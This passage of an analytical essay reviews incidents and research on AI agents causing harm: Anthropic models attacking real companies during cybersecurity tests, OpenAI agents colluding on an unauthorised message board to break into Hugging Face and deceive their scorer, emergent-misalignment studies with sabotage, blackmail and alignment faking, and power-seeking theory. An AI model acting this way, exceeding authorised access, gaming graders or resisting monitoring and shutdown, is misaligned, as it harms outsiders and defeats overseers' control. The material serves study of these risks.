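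- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find its flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It attacked that company in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It attacked neighbouring systems, got into one, and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
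- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. It also got into an outside organisation's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But only about 2 per cent of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, so most of the runs offered little opportunity for such harm.

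The assessment gives two diagnoses, biased reasoning (which Anthropic had also seen in Fable 5's excuses for price-fixing) and recklessness. A driver's reasoning is biased if she talks herself into thinking a red light is still green, and she is reckless if she sees that it is red and drives on. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned task, hid what it had done or worked with other agents.

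### Replaying the episodes with altered facts

To find out why the models acted as they did, the researchers took the record of an episode up to a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen and let it continue. They repeated this many times. Ward and colleagues test for intention in a similar way, by checking what a choice depends on.

The most informative replays of Mythos 5 start just before it committed to publishing the harmful software. When the researchers added signs that the systems were real, the model wrote that they might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent.

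Only a direct statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software as planned. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of replays. Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation by Ward and colleagues' definition, since it acted as if this were true and would have acted differently had it known otherwise. The growing evidence against that belief was not enough to change it without a direct statement.

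The model could recognise that evidence. When separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each result from the episode in isolation, they classed 79 per cent as coming from real systems. During the episode, the model clearly described the results as real only about 1 per cent of the time, described them as simulated 72 per cent of the time, and otherwise ignored the question. This gap probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies were asked directly and had not read the instruction saying there was no internet access. That instruction gave the original model some reason to expect a simulation.

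The model's recent actions also affected whether it stopped. A reminder to leave systems outside the task alone stopped it in 90 per cent of replays when placed immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the momentum from recent actions also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, and the model still interacted with the company's systems in about two thirds of replays. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, nearly all of it read-only. A firmer prohibition in the user's instructions reduced it to zero.

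### Questions and internal readings

The researchers also interrupted the episodes with questions. Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of its answers that it might affect real systems. By the time it published the software, it hardly ever did. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. The share admitting possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see.

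In one exchange, the model estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real. Asked why it was going ahead, it called this estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. When the researchers challenged admissions that a target might be real, the model retracted them in 56 per cent of cases, and stopped or scaled down what it was doing in only 7 per cent.

Answers like these are weak evidence by themselves, because they change with the wording of the question. Opus 4.7 answered 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to be in the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given it permission, it answered every time that its actions were not allowed. It may have recognised its mistake, or it may just have agreed with what the question implied, as sycophantic models do.

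Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to its surroundings as simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of those steps the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool sometimes makes things up, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own. But it is consistent with Anthropic's report, made before it disclosed the incidents, that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals while readings of its internal activity indicated that it was aware of transgressing.

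### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning that the fault lay mainly in the software and arrangements around the models. The models had read that they had no internet access, so they had, "arguably reasonably", taken real systems for simulated ones.

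A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness as the models' two main failures, while maintaining that the test set-up had contributed. The September assessment withdrew the July view. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

The July account had also described the research model's behaviour as somewhat reassuring, because the model stopped by itself once it identified a real company. When the researchers replayed the episode from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

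Written reasoning can still influence what a model does. When the researchers inserted a sentence into the research model's reasoning saying that its surroundings were real, the model backed off in every replay, but it never did so when the sentence said they were simulated. A stated belief can therefore affect a model's behaviour even if it poorly reflects the evidence available to the model. To find out how reliable a stated belief is, an investigator has to change the facts and see whether the statement and the behaviour change with them.

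### Measuring recklessness

Four incidents are too few to show how often a model would behave like this, so Anthropic built simulated versions. One is a capture-the-flag exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Anthropic measures whether the model takes at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another uses ordinary programming jobs that a model can't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. Anthropic also scored biased reasoning in 12 further scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

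| Model, oldest first | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | about 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | about 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | about 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | about 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | about 1.6 |

Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the two newer models in about 30 per cent. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the software running the exercise is designed to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often models face impossible tasks or unclear permission in real work.

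A more basic problem is that whenever a model did severe harm, it had correctly said that some or all of its surroundings were fake. The test therefore can't fully distinguish a model that would do the same to a real company from one that recognises a test. Mythos 5's record outside the simulation makes the first possibility hard to dismiss for that model.

Biased reasoning and recklessness also appear to be separate traits. Mythos 5 reasoned with slightly less bias than Opus 4.7 but did severe harm nearly four times as often. The two newest models had by far the best scores for reasoning, yet did severe harm somewhat more often than Opus 4.7. Recklessness does not look like a single trait either, since Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in the programming jobs but did severe harm in a third of the security exercises. Anthropic warns against relying on these tests for fine comparisons,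 so the small differences may mean nothing.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause in training. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut is fine because the tests won't check for it, appeared in about 2 to 3 per cent of training episodes and did not become more common as training went on. Much of the training also takes place in simulations, which may have taught the models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

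Anthropic probably made the problem worse by its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, only one of them on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released the other because employees found it much more usable and the safety tests of the time showed only a small difference. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of the impossible tasks had an average bias score of 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The employees' preference was itself a proxy, and it did not account for how the model behaved when it could not succeed.

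### Tasks with no solution

Several of Anthropic's models started attacking outsiders only after getting stuck. The research model's target was gone, the early Opus 4.6 had broken its own target, and in one run Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 steps on the right system without finding the flag.

The researchers tested how much this mattered by telling the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. When the model was given this option on discovering that its target was down, it gave up within four steps in every replay. This is strong evidence that its behaviour was driven by avoiding failure rather than by any aim of attacking someone.

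OpenAI found the same cause in a much larger incident. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research systems in July 2026, and into those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model, were taking a difficult security test called ExploitGym without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI attributes the break-ins to reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting goals from one another.

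No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Part of this may be because agents with hard tasks run for longer, and OpenAI reports in its technical account that longer runs were more likely to end up on the message board. But longer runs are how impossible tasks lead to damage, because a persistent agent runs out of permitted approaches and starts trying ones that aren't permitted.

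OpenAI points to training as the reason the agents were so ready to cheat, which persistence doesn't explain. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Cheating of this kind became more common during the training that led to the research model.

The attack on Hugging Face itself did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right flag, which they had worked out by cheating, but they wrongly thought OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The boat in CoastRunners went in circles because each lap earned points, whereas these agents did most of their damage because of a rule that did not exist. A system can evidently cause harm because of what it has learned to expect of a proxy, even when the real score gives it no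 reason to.

### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Two staff members of the AI evaluation non-profit METR and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined the attack even though they realised it was out of scope and unethical. The investigators also found that many agents tried to mislead the automated scorer about how they had reached their answers.

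The investigators had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Some agents gave more than one reason. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. These counts are rough because the investigators did not check them closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack.

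Some agents went beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own task to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues found others that risked failing their own task to run an experiment for everyone else. These goals were instrumental, but they had come to serve the group's success more than the agent's own. Anthropic's finding of no goals beyond the assigned task therefore does not fully apply to OpenAI's agents.

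Pressure from other agents also weakened restraint. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents refused outright, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

### From indifference to deception

All of the agents in these cases saw at least some signs that they might be harming outsiders, so none of the cases was purely an accident on their part. The cases differ in how clear the signs were and how the agents interpreted them.

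| Agents | Step on the scale | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Indifference, bordering on recklessness | Only 1% of its reasoning passages asked whether a target might be unrelated to the exercise |
| Research model | Recklessness | It checked whether the internet was real, but misread the results and seldom backed off in replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Recklessness | It knew that the company was real and did not check whether it had permission |
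| Mythos 5 | Recklessness, the most serious of the four | It wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong, then explained away the signs |
| OpenAI's agents | Recklessness towards Hugging Face, deception as a means towards the scorer | Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined in |

If later work confirms that Mythos 5 privately recognised that its targets were real, its behaviour will look more reckless, but it still won't be malevolent. Neither company's account suggests that any agent valued the damage for its own sake. A malevolent agent would also have had little reason to take the exit that Anthropic offered the research model.

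The companies' conduct can be placed on the same scale. Anthropic's part was mostly an accident because it did not know that internet access was open, though it had seen recklessness in its models before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an earlier model that, when asked to end one job, also shut down others. OpenAI's part is harder to call an accident because in late May, more than a month before the attack, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not see the significance of the messages. It restarted the tests after fixing that problem.

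### Rival readings

Some commentators put more weight on the set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". That fairly describes how Anthropic's models reached the internet, since access was open, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had identified as real.

The programmer Simon Willison calls the Hugging Face incident an "accidental attack". Willison (2026) suspects that the main cause was training that rewards a model for results a computer can check. A test by Anthropic gives this idea some support. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack repeated parts of the attack in simulation, while no released Claude model did. "Accidental" describes OpenAI's intentions better than the agents' behaviour, since many of the agents had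 written that the attack was wrong. The agents spent several days breaking into another company, which took far more effort than submitting the flag they already had. This fits poorly with the view of an expert quoted by Fortune (2026), who sees a broader tendency for models to take "the path of least resistance" regardless of the rules.

Scott Alexander's reading in *The Hugging Face Incident* (Astral Codex Ten) fits that effort better. He calls the episode a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. On his account, training leaves a model with several layers of goals: completing the current task, repeating the kinds of action that led to success before, and gaining abilities that help it succeed in general. The last two could explain why agents collected passwords they had no immediate use for. They explain less well why some agents gave up their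 own chance of success to help others, which may have more to do with OpenAI training its models to work in teams.

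## Whether training on a flawed reward produces hostile behaviour

The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 were reckless, and some tried to deceive their scorer, but none appeared to value the damage. Training on a flawed reward might still make a model hostile. A model that earns reward by cheating may learn only that trick, or it may learn a broader lesson that changes how it behaves in other situations. In some experiments, the resulting models sabotaged safety research or wrote that AI should enslave people.

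### What a rewarded cheat can teach

A language model learns from text by and about all sorts of people, and it can continue a text in the manner of any of them. Training it to be an assistant makes a helpful, honest manner far more likely than the rest. The leading explanation for why cheating spreads to hostile behaviour is that rewarding a cheat makes the model more likely to act like a cheating character in general, and so to do other things that such characters do.

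A small calculation shows the logic. Suppose a model writes as a conscientious programmer 99 per cent of the time and as an unscrupulous one 1 per cent of the time. The conscientious programmer cheats on 1 test in 100 and the unscrupulous one on 90 in 100. After seeing one cheat, an observer should put the probability that it came from the unscrupulous programmer at

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

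and after a second cheat by the same programmer at 0.99. Training doesn't carry out this sum, but it strengthens whatever produced the rewarded output, which would move the model in the same direction. If the instructions had allowed the cheat, both programmers would use it equally often, and the probability would stay at 0.01. So if this explanation is right, permission to cheat during training should limit the spread even when the model goes on cheating.

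A model could also learn something narrower. It might learn a few tricks, such as ending a program before the tests run, and behave normally wherever they don't apply. Or it might learn what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, forming beliefs about what its grader rewards and acting on them. OpenAI compares this to an image classifier that learned to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken rather than the disease it showed. Misconduct that no grader would reward is therefore the best sign that something like character has changed.

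### Insecure code and harmless cheats

In 2024 Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to game simple tasks will go on to tamper with its own reward. The researchers trained a model on increasingly serious cheats, beginning with political flattery. The model did go on to tamper with its reward, but very rarely. It altered the code that set the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and tried to hide the change in seven of them. A model without that training never altered that code in 100,000 trials.

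*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader change. The researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. When they asked it eight selected questions on other subjects, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the further-trained model's rate was about 6 per cent. The paper's title has become the usual name for broad misconduct that follows from narrow training.

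Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The second control is more informative because only the code's apparent purpose differed. An honest teacher and a saboteur might both write flawed code for a security class, so writing it there is no evidence of bad character.

Hidden security flaws are already harmful, however, so this experiment doesn't show the effect of training a model to game a score. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 and smaller models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on short tasks, such as stuffing an answer with the keywords that a grader would count. GPT-4.1 then preferred graders who knew less, fantasised about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. About 12 per cent of its answers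 to questions like Betley's were misaligned. The smaller models changed less. In both studies the models imitated written examples, so neither shows what happens when a model finds a cheat itself and is rewarded for it.

OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and it started to suggest robbing a bank or running a Ponzi scheme as ways to make money. To look for the cause, they separated the model's internal activity into simpler components and found one, which they call a "misaligned persona" feature, that mediated the change. This is more direct evidence for the character explanation than any set of the model's answers.

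### When the model earns reward for cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through extra training documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the training of Anthropic's real models, choosing ones where the cheats would work.

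As the model learned to cheat, it also showed more misconduct on tests that were not part of its training. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked about its goals, it planned in its reasoning for half of the answers to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

In a method the researchers call inoculation prompting, they told the model during training that the cheats were acceptable. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The two-programmer calculation predicts this result, which is hard to explain if the cheating itself causes the misconduct.

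In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. They averaged ten measures of misconduct. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. In another, a trading assistant could falsely accuse a human colleague of breaking securities law, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading.

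Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat. It did not rise in models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the increase. Models trained with prompts that permitted cheating, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", showed about as much misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults. One document retold the story of the CoastRunners boat as an early warning that engineers had since put to good use. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored higher for misconduct (0.37 to 0.55) than cheating models that had not seen the documents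 (0.25 to 0.36).

There were four runs with the documents and five without. If the documents had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 126 chance of the four runs with documents getting the four highest scores. A developer relying on the model's stated view of cheating would have expected the opposite result.

Permission during training may not always work either. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, on different open models, that found no measurable benefit.

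### How strong the evidence of hostility is

All of these experiments made cheating far easier than it would normally be. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model the cheats beforehand, and Jose and Stastny hinted at them in the instructions. The effect also varies widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced Betley's result on GPT-4o, but found that only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code became misaligned in both runs. Researchers have also trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, to cheat in many ways without first describing the cheats. Both models cheated often but showed almost no wider misconduct.

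Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack supports the same conclusion, since the only version of Opus 4.8 that repeated parts of the attack was the one trained to reward hack. Heavy exposure to rewarded cheating can evidently change what a model will do to outsiders, but the exposure in Anthropic's ordinary training was not enough to produce the same behaviour in that test.

The hostile answers are probably role play, as some people believe, since a model that writes about enslaving humanity sounds very like the evil computers in its training text. OpenAI's persona feature suggests something similar. But a model playing a saboteur can still do as much damage as a sincere one if it has access to real files. Whether the behaviour is role play matters more for predicting how long it will last, because a model might drop a role as easily as it took it up.

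It is also doubtful whether any of these models had a lasting hostile goal. Betley's model gave unobjectionable answers to the selected questions about four times in five, which would be odd if it had such a goal. The more serious actions also had an evident use. The false accusation would expand the AI's own role, blackmail would keep the monitor away, and a weakened detection tool would let cheating continue. These acts are closer to deception as a means than to harm for its own sake.

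The remarks about enslaving people sound more like malevolence, but the model gave up nothing to make them. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would give the model repeated chances in dissimilar settings to hurt someone when doing so would lower its own score. If it kept taking them, that would be good evidence of a stable wish to harm.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also start cheating without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

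Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a dishonest submission marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example accounts for only part of the rise from 7 to 94 per cent, because the team instructions also said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 (44 per cent) cheated. In a separate experiment that held the instructions constant, adding one accepted cheat to an otherwise honest record still raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent.

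An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows the agent a method that passes the test. Both effects seem to matter, because the "accepted" label made copying much more common, and even a rejected cheat shows how to get past the faulty test.

An honest agent's warning worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 per cent when the record showed that it had.

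The cheating continued on a second problem in the same conversation, where 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had started with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others, yet all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next problem. The change in behaviour therefore seems to have depended mostly on what the agent could see at the time.

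Susceptibility also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid did not test for hostility, and the cheats harmed nobody outside the exercise. The experiments show how quickly a group can abandon a rule, but they do not show that it becomes hostile to people.

### How often recent models cheat

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than rival models. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also sells private tests to AI developers. The tracker's reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

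The cheating described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
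| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grok 4.7 is also recent but cheated in half of its runs, so newer models don't always cheat less. The estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

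The choice of test makes an even bigger difference. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports cheating rates of about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 10 per cent for Fable 5.2 on a benchmark still in development. In one scenario, adding a line saying that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment, but it suggests that the newest models' good scores may come partly from recognising a test.

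Tests on security tasks earlier in the year produced worse results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports cheating in 37.1 per cent of passing runs across 22 models. Strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on such tasks, and that most of them would not admit it. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which uses more varied office and programming tasks, found rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent in 13 earlier models.

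There are fewer figures from real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used programming agents. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 per cent contained a severe attempt to evade monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests had been converted.

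These rates are only indirect evidence about hostility. A model that seldom cheats during training is seldom rewarded for cheating, so it has less chance to learn anything worse from it. Low rates are reassuring only if the model cheats as rarely in training as it does in the published tests.

### Whether the absence of malice is stable

The simplest optimisers cannot become malicious, whatever reward they are trained on. The program that steered the CoastRunners boat could only steer a boat, and it had no representation of people, so it could not wish them harm. The same is true of a pricing program that keeps a table of profits. Language models are different because they have learned from text full of threats, revenge and cruelty. If they behave without malice, that is partly because of their training, and further training can change it.

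The change can also be hard to detect. Betley and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions when the phrase was present and to almost none when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

Training can also reverse the damage, though not always completely. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model standard safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Safety training on a wider range of situations was more effective, as was closing the loopholes so that the model never learned to cheat.

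The experiments show that a model can start by gaming a score and end up sabotaging, blackmailing or framing people, though no one trained it to. They do not show that a flawed reward usually makes a model hostile, and none has produced a model that reliably pursues harm for its own sake. Most current models therefore behave non-malevolently, but it is unsafe to assume that a language model will do so however it is later trained.

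## Whether harm without malice can become catastrophic

The best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe involves no hostility at all. On this argument, a system could kill everyone, or permanently take away people's control over the future, by pursuing an ordinary goal too well. It has four premises:

1. People give the system a goal that differs from what they want.
2. The system is capable enough to reshape much of the world.
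3. Some things help with almost any goal, such as resources and staying in operation, so the system pursues them at people's expense.
4. People fail to correct it in time.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. Wiener's bottle factory has the wrong goal, for example, but an owner who checks the warehouse can still stop it. There is already good evidence that people give machines flawed goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes shows how such a flaw can lead to unlimited losses, but it assumes that the machine can go on optimising. Much of the dispute is about whether machines with very different goals would all seek power.

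### Harmless goals and common means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. A chess-playing robot, for example, can't win games while switched off and could win more with extra computers. Omohundro expected any sufficiently advanced system to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He reasoned about what a rational system would do, but had no proof or experiment to support his argument.

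Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

An agent may not seek power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help most people with their goals, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the argument for catastrophe also depends on *how much* power an agent seeks. Most people want to be paid every month, but few would rob a bank and hardly any want to rule the world. The argument therefore has to show that many kinds of agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity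 permanently.

### Switching off or staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into theorems. In a small example of how they work, a robot can either switch off for good or stay on and then settle permanently in room A or room B. The three endings are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, in an unknown order.

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best first move |
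|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six because it keeps two endings open, while switching off leaves only one. If staying on kept 99 rooms open as possible endings, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. They consider every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states of the world. If the endings available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the choice with more endings as favour the other. In many environments, shutdown is modelled as a single state the agent cannot leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

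"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by the best score an agent can achieve, averaged over randomly drawn goals. If each ending's value is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one ending can expect a score of ½. An agent that can choose the better of two can expect ⅔, and one that can choose the best of k can expect k/(k + 1).

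However, room A is also the best ending in only two of the six cases, so the count isn't specific to shutdown. Turner and colleagues note that such robots will tend not to stay in any particular spot. Keeping options open can also protect things people value. In another of their examples, a robot in a room with a vase will usually avoid breaking it straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

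The theorems cover only perfectly optimal agents that can fully observe a world with a finite number of states. The step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from everyone else is a conjecture, as the paper acknowledges. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the requirement of optimality and extends the result to a wide range of decision-making, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

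### Random goals and trained goals

Gallow also starts from random goals but reaches a much weaker conclusion. If an agent's desires favour no outcome in advance, and how much it wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants another, then in a single choice between any two options it is equally likely to prefer either.

This result is compatible with the table. The robot had reason to stay on only because it could choose a room later. If a coin toss picks the room instead, staying on is worth the average of A and B, which is better than switching off in two rows, worse in two and equal in two.

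Gallow finds that random desires favour choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's present desires in place, or give it more choices later, but create no general bias towards survival or resources. The biases can be small. In one illustration, three options that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent, instead of a third each. Even the bias towards keeping present desires is disputed, since Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

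This undermines the claim that catastrophe is the *default* result of random desires, but the risk could still be higher than most people would accept. Gallow also proves that, in a realistic choice among three options, an agent with random desires has at least a 25 per cent chance of picking any given one, and one of the three could be to disempower humanity.

Nobody plans to give a powerful system random desires, though, and Thorstad mainly objects that we learn little about a trained agent by counting possible goals. Someone who helps an old woman across the road could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. If we shuffled the values that person assigns to the four outcomes, most arrangements would favour a crime, but the person isn't kind merely by luck.

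The count also depends on how people describe the options. Suppose the robot has ten standby modes that differ only in the colour of a light. Switching off then leads to ten of the twelve endings, so it is best in five cases out of six. In Thorstad's version, shutdown becomes a closed "Dreamland" of many connected states where the agent counts sheep. If the theorem predicted real behaviour, adding such states would make machines accept being switched off. It surely wouldn't, so the number of endings is a poor guide to what real agents will do, and the theorem loses much of its force as a prediction.

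Thorstad is less convincing about why trained goals should be safe. In Russell's thought experiment, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model will do many hours into a difficult task. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognising that it was unethical.

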